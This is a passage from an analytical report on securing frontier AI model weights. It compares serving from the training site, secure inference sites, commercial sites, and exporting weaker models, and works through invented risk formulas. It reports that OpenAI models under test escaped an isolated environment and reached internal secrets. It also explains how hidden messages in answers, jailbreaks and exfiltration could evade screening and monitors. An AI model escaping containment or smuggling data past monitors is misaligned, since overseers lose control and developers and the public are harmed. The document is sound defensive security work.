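| Licker and colleagues | Kimi-K2 | 1.2 seconds |
| LMSYS, older method | Kimi-K2, about 1 TB | 53 seconds |
| LMSYS, newer method | Kimi-K2, about 1 TB | 7.2 seconds |

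The systems used different hardware and were timed differently, so the table doesn't rank them. But even LMSYS's 7.2 seconds works out to more than 1 terabit per second, over a million times the 1 Mbit/s outbound limit in the earlier example.

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for the shortest possible transfer:

T = max(M/B, m/b)

M is the size of the model and B is the combined speed at which the training servers can send. For each generating server, m is the size of the part of the model it needs and b is the speed at which it can receive. The server that takes longest to receive its part sets the limit. Kimi-K2 takes up 2.05 TB at 16 bits per parameter. With 32 training servers that each send 400 GB per second, the first term is 0.16 seconds. Four generating servers share one copy of the model, so each needs about 0.51 TB, which takes about 1.3 seconds to receive at 400 GB per second.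 The researchers' system took 2.12 times the minimum, or a little under 3 seconds.

Over a 1 Gbit/s link to another city, the same update would take about four and a half hours. Jiang and colleagues found that, even inside one building, weight transfers left GPUs idle for up to 27 percent of the running time in one production workload.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has nevertheless spread reinforcement learning over two continents. Clusters in the United States and Europe generated answers while its trillion-parameter Composer 2 model trained. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer uploaded a compressed list of weight changes, a few gigabytes in size, to ordinary cloud storage after every step, and each cluster rebuilt the model from it.

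Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives a higher average for a sample setup, about 22 GB per update compared with 1.1 TB for the full model. Fireworks AI ran the generation for Cursor and sells this service, so it has an interest in showing that distance doesn't matter. But independent work in *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) also suggests that distance matters little. It tested smaller models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, across up to four regions, and throughput came within 9 percent of an ideal setup in a single data center.

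The updates are small because of rounding, as Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains. In the common bfloat16 format, rounding discards any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value. For a typical weight of 0.019, that is 0.000074. One step of reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded value usually stays the same. Hugging Face draws on *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), which found that about 99 percent of weights were unchanged from one step to the next in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

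The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up. After about 25 steps in the same direction, the typical weight's rounded value changes too. The saving is therefore largest between consecutive steps and much smaller for a release that follows thousands of steps. The remote clusters need a full copy to start from, and Fireworks AI sends a new one periodically.

Reinforcement learning can therefore use remote clusters to generate answers, but only if each one holds a complete, current copy of the model. Cursor could accept the risk of theft more easily than most developers because Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, so a thief would have gained only Cursor's additional training. A developer that isolates its cluster to protect a secret model can't let copies leave the site, and a 22 GB update would also take two days to send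 with outbound traffic limited to 1 Mbit/s. It has to generate the answers beside the trainer, which requires a large inference cluster on the site even if it has no customers.

### The path for questions and answers

Customers' questions differ from training problems in that anyone can write them. A cautious developer could handle a question in six steps:

1. A server outside the site receives the question and checks the customer's account.
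2. The question waits in a staging area while software screens it for malicious content.
3. It enters the enclave through an inward diode.
4. The accelerators run the model and remove its hidden reasoning from the answer.
5. The answer leaves through an outward diode, behind the outbound limit.
6. The outside server passes it to the customer.

Together, the two diodes form a two-way connection. An attacker can put instructions into questions and read the results in the answers. The company has to keep this path open as long as it serves customers.

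Thiergart and colleagues propose screening all data that an AI model might read, and they count attempts to jailbreak the model (to talk it out of its safety training) as malicious content. They concede that the best available detection does not stop sophisticated adversaries. Their draft has people review what the software flags, or at least a sample of it. If customers send a billion questions a day and the software flags one in 10,000, it will flag 100,000 a day. A public service would probably refuse those questions, which is safe but annoys customers whose questions are innocent.

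An attacker may send a question that exploits a bug in the software that reads it. This is more likely with images and video than with plain text, because the programs that decode them are complicated. An attacker may also persuade the model to misuse its tools. The developer can limit this danger by running tools outside the site and giving the serving copy of the model access only to the conversation.

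It may also activate malicious code already inside, which then hides data in the wording of the answers. Suppose the code hides one bit in each token, and answers are 500 tokens long. The 4-bit version of the 2-trillion-parameter model contains 8 trillion bits, so the thief would need 16 billion answers. At a million questions a day, that takes about 44 years. Stealing 1 MB of training code would take only 16,000 answers, or 23 minutes at the same rate. Hidden messages are therefore a much more practical way to steal the ideas behind the weights than the weights themselves, and a training site holds far more of those ideas than a deployment data center does.

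Malicious code can steal weights much faster if it fills the whole channel, and a popular service needs a high-capacity channel. To serve 100 million of the ten-page readers in the estimate by Brown and colleagues, the site must send an average of 278 Mbit/s, and at that rate the code could send out the 4-bit weights in eight hours. Somebody would notice the missing answers, but perhaps not in time to stop the theft. To make the theft take 30 days, the developer would have to cap the channel at about 3 Mbit/s, enough for 1.1 million readers.

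Serving from the training site removes one weakness of exporting the weights. A thief who smuggles out a 32-byte key has nothing to decrypt, because there is no encrypted copy of the weights outside the site.

The developer can also keep customers away from the training machines by building a second enclave for serving on the same site. Since the draft bars a direct network connection between enclaves, two custodians would carry each new version across on an encrypted drive. Writing, checking and reading 1 TB takes under two hours at 500 MB per second, and the drive never leaves the site. An intruder who broke in through customer queries would find one finished model, but not the checkpoints, the training code or the next model. This seems clearly better than letting customer queries into the training enclave, although moving the weights between enclaves is still technically an export.

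### How many chips the customers need

An estimate can start from the 64-server cluster that Jiang and colleagues used, which has 512 H100 GPUs, half of which generate answers. Licker and colleagues report measurements for another large model, DeepSeek-V3, on 64 H100s. With each GPU handling 32 requests at a time, each request received 36 tokens per second, so one GPU generated about 1,150 tokens per second, or 100 million a day.

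Ten pages are about 7,500 tokens, assuming an average of four characters per token. If demand were perfectly even, one GPU could serve about 13,300 readers, and the 256 generating GPUs could serve 3.4 million. A service with 100 million readers would need about 7,500 GPUs.

| Demand | H100 GPUs needed |
|---|---|
| 100 million people who each read ten pages a day | 7,500 |
| The same, if the model writes nine tokens of hidden reasoning for each token the reader sees | 75,000 |
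| 1 million AI agents that write without a pause | 31,000 |

Agents have the largest effect on how much serving capacity is needed. One agent working around the clock at 36 tokens per second uses as much capacity as 415 readers. If each GPU draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 75,000 GPUs need about 113 megawatts that the training run can't use.

These figures are rough because they leave out the computing needed to process the questions and the spare GPUs a service needs for peaks in demand. A model larger than DeepSeek-V3 would usually need more computing per token, while newer chips produce more tokens each. Still, the estimate suggests that a company could serve a great many readers from one large site, though serving millions of busy agents there would be much harder.

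Expanding the site is also slow. In the SL5 design, every additional accelerator for the model must be installed in a shielded Red Zone, which only the most thoroughly vetted people may enter without an escort. If demand rose suddenly, it could easily grow faster than the developer can build. A developer that exports its weights can instead rent servers wherever they are available.

### Distance, outages and competition with training

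Distance adds little to the wait for a written answer. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a user 10,000 kilometers away takes at least 100 milliseconds. A 500-token answer takes about 14 seconds to generate at 36 tokens per second, and few readers would notice another tenth of a second. The delay affects spoken conversation more, and an agent that calls an outside tool 1,000 times over that distance loses at least 100 seconds. Some customers also have to keep their data in their own country, so a single site can't serve all of them.

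A single site is more vulnerable to outages. If it works 99.9 percent of the time, customers are without service for nearly nine hours a year. Two independent sites with the same reliability would be down at the same time for only about 30 seconds a year, though in practice a shared software fault can stop both. Repairs in a Red Zone also take longer, because technicians without the highest clearance need an escort.

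Sharing a site can also disrupt training. During the Composer 2 run, the services for generation and for the practice environments failed many times, sometimes completely, but the training job continued. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes this to keeping those services separate from training. On a single site, a power or cooling failure could stop generation, training and service to customers together.

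The developer can build a second full enclave elsewhere and carry the weights there, or use a separate secure inference site of the kind RAND proposes. Both options require the courier and second building that serving from the training site avoids.

Sharing a site has one economic advantage. Customers ask fewer questions at night, so the idle GPUs can generate answers for reinforcement learning. Training can tolerate some delay, since many methods work with answers from a slightly outdated version of the model. But when customers and researchers both want the GPUs, one group has to wait. If Thiergart and colleagues are right that internal research will be worth more than sales, that group will increasingly be the customers. In that case, a company that has promised them reliable service will have to buy capacity elsewhere and export weights after all.

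### Exporting only a weaker model

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping its strongest model inside the isolated network and exporting a smaller one. It can make the smaller model entirely within that network by distillation, which means training it to imitate the strong model's answers. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up 100 GB at 4 bits per parameter, a tenth of the size of the 2-trillion-parameter model, and fits on a single accelerator with 192 GB of memory. The developer needs far fewer chips to serve it and can place them near customers.

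Thiergart and colleagues allow something similar on a small scale. Lower-risk models may run outside the Weight Enclaves, though still on the isolated network. For example, the strong model can plan an experiment and have a less capable model outside carry it out. The developer decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, so a company that wants to sell a new model has a reason to set the threshold just above that model's capabilities.

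For many tasks, customers may hardly miss the strongest model. Cursor's Composer 2, though not a distilled model, shows how well a specialized model can perform. In March 2026 it scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, Cursor's own programming test, against 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Cursor's developers believe is probably larger. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench, a public test, where Composer 2 scored 61.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 66.5 in Cursor's runs and 75.1 in OpenAI's. The public result is the better guide to what customers would lose, because a company's own test tends to favor the model it trained for that kind of work.

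Someone who steals the smaller model gets a working model that nobody else can switch off or monitor. Like the developer, the thief needs only one accelerator to run it instead of eight. The thief also learns the smaller model's architecture, which may resemble the larger model's, and gets some of the larger model's skills, because distillation copied them.

How much protection an exported model needs depends on how much better it is than the models anyone can download. A thief gains almost nothing by stealing a model that is no better than those, but a model that is well ahead of them is a valuable secret.

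A state with good engineers and enough chips could also improve a stolen model through further training. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, which scored 36.0 on CursorBench, and added 25 points this way. Exporting the weaker model does limit the damage, because the state would still have to pay for that training and would not obtain the strong model's weights. But the developer should judge the risk by what the model could become after more training, rather than by its scores at export.

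A developer could choose which models to export by age instead of size. On a four-month release schedule, it could export each model only when its successor is ready, so that customers and thieves are always one version behind. This works for protecting a lead over rivals, but not if the older model is already dangerous in the wrong hands, because it will be just as capable four months later.

Both versions of the plan fail when customers need the strongest model. A company that searches its software for flaws before attackers find them can't rely on a weaker model if the attackers may have a stronger one. The older model is also useless to a laboratory with a problem that only the newest can solve. If a competitor sells its best model, these customers will buy from the competitor, and the developer will lose the income it needs for the next training run.

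The developer can have a weaker model outside the site answer most questions and send in only the hard ones. If 5 percent of the traffic from 100 million readers reaches the site, it needs to send out 14 Mbit/s instead of 278, and stealing the 4-bit weights through that channel takes almost a week instead of eight hours. The number of GPUs needed inside falls from 7,500 to about 375, assuming optimistically that hard questions don't need longer answers than easy ones. The site still has to accept questions from the public, and an attacker can make a malicious question hard enough to be sent in.

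## Comparing the designs by attack probability

A developer that sells access to its models can serve them from the training site, export the weights to a few secure inference sites, or export them to many commercial sites that receive the decryption key only after attestation. It can also keep its strongest model inside the training cluster and export a weaker one. An attacker will look for the easiest way in, so comparing these designs requires identifying how each could fail and estimating how likely that is.

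### What an attacker needs

The isolated training cluster is a target in all four designs. The table shows what each design adds to that risk.

| Design | What the attacker must obtain | A single failure that could be enough | How long the exposure lasts | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving from the training site | Decrypted weights and a way to get them out | Insiders who can both open the files and carry them out | As long as the site answers the public | Customers' accounts, or the whole connection |
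| A few secure inference sites | A package and its data key, or decrypted weights from one site | Control of a machine that handles both the package and the key | From the first shipment until each site destroys its last copy | Future shipments, and keys it has not yet released |
| Many commercial sites with attested key release | The same, from any one of many sites | One approved server that gives up the data key | The same, at many more sites and with more forgotten copies | Approval of a chip, program or site |
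| Export of a weaker model only | The weaker model from any site, but the strongest only from the training cluster | Any failure above, but it exposes only the weaker model | Until anyone can download a model that is just as good | Future versions and updates |

No revocation can recall weights that a thief has already decrypted, so the probability of a first theft matters most.

### A simple model

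Suppose a developer makes *M* exports a year, and a thief has a probability *e* of getting usable weights from any one of them. The developer also has *N* sites, and a thief has a probability *h* of stealing the weights from any one site in a year. If these events are independent, the chances of at least one theft in a year are:

Export risk = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴹ

Site risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴺ

1 − *e* is the chance that one export is safe, and (1 − *e*)ᴹ is the chance that all *M* exports are safe. Nobody has published measurements of *e* or *h*, so all the inputs in the next table are invented.

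| Example | *M* | *e* | *N* | *h* | Export risk | Site risk | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty commercial sites | 12 | 0.1% | 20 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| One commercial site | 12 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Three secure sites | 12 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

With twenty commercial sites, most of the risk comes from storing and running the weights. Exports become the larger risk only if *e* exceeds roughly *Nh*/*M*, or about 0.83 percent. With one site, that threshold falls to about 0.042 percent, which is less than half the assumed value of *e*.

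The export procedure matters more when a developer protects its destinations better. A perfect export procedure would lower the total from 10.6 to 9.5 percent for twenty sites, and from 1.7 to 0.5 percent for one site. A developer can also reduce the risk by exporting less often. If the three secure sites received three exports a year instead of twelve, their total would fall from 1.5 to 0.6 percent.

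The model applies *e* once per export, no matter how many sites receive it. This is right for a mistake in approving or encrypting the package, but each site needs its own courier shipment. Twelve exports a year to twenty sites make 240 shipments. If *e* applied to each shipment, the export risk would be 21 percent, more than twice the site risk.

The number of sites then hardly affects which risk is larger, because each new site adds twelve shipments as well as its own yearly risk. Shipping is the larger risk whenever the risk per shipment is above 0.042 percent. The developer could deliver each package to one site and copy it to the others over encrypted links, but attackers could target those links.

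The model also assigns every site the same risk, but a state would look for the weakest one. Suppose nineteen sites each have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and one has a risk of 5 percent. The total yearly risk is 6.8 percent. Closing the weak site would lower it to 1.9 percent, while making the other nineteen perfectly safe would lower it only to 5 percent. This supports elsiejang1's warning that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data center that runs them.

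### When failures are linked

Sites that look separate may depend on the same key service or signing system. An attacker who takes over the key service can request keys for every site, and one who steals the signing keys may be able to approve a malicious serving program everywhere. If *c* is the yearly probability of such a failure, the total risk becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *e*)ᴹ(1 − *h*)ᴺ

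With an invented *c* of 2 percent, the total for twenty commercial sites rises from 10.6 to 12.4 percent. For three secure sites, it more than doubles, from 1.5 to 3.5 percent. Better guards at the sites would not reduce that increase.

A shared service can undo isolation. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment through a flaw in an internal software service. The models also reached hundreds of secrets stored in the company's own systems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). OpenAI's technical report concludes that security controls must be independent of each other.

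Independence is the weakest assumption in the model, and it can make the result too high or too low. Suppose all twenty commercial sites have the same flaw, so that attackers breach either all of them or none. If each site's yearly risk is 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one theft is also 0.5 percent, rather than the 9.5 percent the formula gives. The formula for sites therefore overstates the risk when sites share a weakness that is already included in *h*, but understates it when a shared service adds a new way in, as in the example with *c*.

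Dependence between layers of protection, by contrast, raises the risk. A thief who attacks an export needs both the encrypted package and the data key. If the chance of getting each is 3 percent and the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 0.09 percent, close to the assumed value of *e*. But suppose the same administrator manages both, so that a thief who gets one has a 50 percent chance of getting the other. The chance of getting both is then 1.5 percent, and the annual risk from twelve exports is about 17 percent instead of 1 percent.

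That is well above the 0.83 percent threshold, so exports would become the larger risk even with twenty commercial sites. A developer should therefore pay particular attention to people and machines that could defeat two layers at once.

### Published estimates of theft

The expert assessment in RAND's 2024 report is the closest published substitute for the invented inputs. RAND scored its 38 attack routes from 1 to 5, and each score stands for a range of probabilities that one operation succeeds. The table gives some of the results for a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

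| Attack route | Estimated chance of success | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Additional, less secure copies | Over 80% | Commercial sites and backups |
| Bribes and cooperation | Over 80% | All four designs |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 60–80% | Training cluster and secure inference sites |
| Vendors with access to information | 60–80% | Commercial sites |
| Secret material that undermines a protocol | 40–60% | Key service and signing system |
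| Penetration of physical hardware security | 40–60% | Attested key release |

These numbers are far higher than 0.5 percent, but they measure something different. RAND counted an attack as successful if it helped the attacker get closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed several more steps. It also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 security, plus whatever defense the attack targeted. The experts disagreed widely about physical attacks, human intelligence and access to isolated networks, all of which matter for an export.

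A developer could estimate the chance that a chain of attacks succeeds by multiplying RAND's scores for the steps. If an attacker had to enter an air-gapped network, obtain secret material and break the hardware's protection, the score ranges would give a chance of about 10 to 29 percent. This assumes the steps are independent, and a secure site should have better defenses than the ones RAND had in mind.

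The yearly risk *h* also depends on how often attackers try. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the invented figure of 0.5 percent corresponds to one serious attempt per site every 20 years, or one a year across 20 sites. RAND says even the most advanced states carry out such operations infrequently. But a developer with one of the strongest models should expect to be a target, so 0.5 percent may well be too low for an ordinary commercial site.

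Aiming for SL5 does not guarantee a lower probability of theft. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines the top level of weight security as a 95 percent chance of defeating one attempt by a top state to steal the weights in under two months. RAND's definition includes no such percentage. A site that only just met Dean's standard would have a yearly risk of 5 percent if it faced one attempt a year, and about 26 percent if it faced six independent attempts.

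Forecasts of actual theft are also high, but the evidence behind them is thin. *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, showed a 57 percent chance that weights from a frontier developer would be stolen or leaked before 2030. Only six people had made a forecast. Another Metaculus page showed 68 percent for the same question. If the lower figure covers the five years from January 2025, it corresponds to about 16 percent a year. Dean also reports that an anonymous poll of security professionals found a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030.

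The invented example with twenty commercial sites gives a 43 percent attack probability over five years. This is close to the Metaculus figures, but probably by coincidence, because the Metaculus forecast covers every frontier developer and includes accidental leaks.

The historical record can't settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The known leaks of LLaMA and a Mistral model came from people who had received the weights with permission. Even if five developers each faced an 18 percent risk of theft per year, there would be about a one in 20 chance that none of them had a theft in three years. A state that stole weights would also have good reason to keep it secret.

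### Replacing the inputs with tests

Brown and colleagues offer a formula that a developer could partly fill in by testing its own sites. It applies to an intruder who already has access to the weights and is sending them out slowly:

Chance of success = (1 − *p*)ᵀ

*p* is the chance that the developer detects the intruder on any given day, and *T* is the number of days the transfer takes. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant and that a thief who is caught partway gets nothing useful.

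At a 1 Mbit/s cap, the 4-bit version of the 2-trillion-parameter model takes 93 days to send. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of noticing the transfer each day, the thief succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. If compression shortens the transfer to 23 days, the thief succeeds 31 percent of the time. The data key takes almost no time to send, so this kind of detection doesn't help protect it.

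The developer can estimate *h* by multiplying this result by the yearly chance of a break-in. It can estimate *p* by hiring a team to imitate a slow theft and recording how long its own staff take to notice. The chance of a break-in is harder to measure, because no hired team can imitate an SL5 attacker.

For that part, the developer still needs expert judgment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how feasible each attack was and how well defenses could stop it, then compared the answers to find where protection was too weak. They applied this method to algorithmic ideas, but a developer could apply it to its planned export procedure and actual sites. The results would be more informative than RAND's scores for an average company, although the experts might still disagree most about the strongest attackers.

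### The case for and against each design

Serving from the training site avoids exporting the weights and keeping copies at distant sites. In the model, this is less risky than using twenty commercial sites if opening the training site to customers adds less than 10.6 percentage points of yearly risk, and less risky than using three secure sites if it adds less than 1.5 points.

The main objection to serving customers from the training cluster is that it lets the public send data to the place with the most to steal, so a theft could do more damage than the loss of one exported model. The site's limited supply of chips is also a commercial drawback. In any design that serves customers, an intruder could hide weights in the model's answers. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the enormous number of requests that users normally make helps the attacker,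 while the size of the weights and the predictability of the model's work help the defender. Because the work is predictable, the defender should be able to recompute a sample of answers on another machine and look for differences.

A few secure inference sites keep customers away from the training cluster without spreading the weights widely. An intruder at a site built to RAND's August 2026 design would find no training code or unreleased models. But if such sites are as safe as their designers hope, the export procedure becomes the main weakness. For three sites with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent each and twelve exports a year, *e* would have to be below 0.025 percent for exports to be the smaller risk. A developer would have trouble showing that any procedure is that safe. The sites' restrictions also exclude many of the customers who would pay for them.

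Deploying the strongest model at many commercial sites can give the most customers access to it. Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for models that need SL4 or SL5 protection. The developer can withdraw approval from one server without affecting the others.

A thief needs only one server, and the number of sites is likely to grow. Elsiejang1 notes that US policy since July 2025 has promoted exporting complete AI systems, including chips and models, to partner countries. A partner government could order the operator to open the building, which would make the known physical attacks on approved chips practical.

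Exporting only a weaker model keeps the strongest weights out of all these places. It also prevents distillation of the strongest model, an attack the probability model doesn't include, because outsiders can't train an imitation on answers they never receive. RAND gives a top-priority state operation a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding at distillation. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that models copied this way typically perform significantly worse than the original, so distillation is less serious than stealing the weights.

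A developer comparing this design with the others has to consider damage as well as probability. Suppose stealing the weaker model does a tenth as much damage as stealing the strongest one. A 10.6 percent risk of losing the weaker model is then about as bad as a 1.1 percent risk of losing the strongest, which is slightly better than the 1.5 percent for three secure sites. If stealing the weaker model does more than about 14 percent as much damage, this design is no longer better than three secure sites.

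Damage may not shrink in proportion to a model's abilities, though. If the weaker model can already help someone build a dangerous weapon, keeping the stronger one in the training cluster does not prevent that use. Thiergart and colleagues also say SL5 should protect outputs that an adversary could use for distillation, and a distilled model's training data consists of those outputs.
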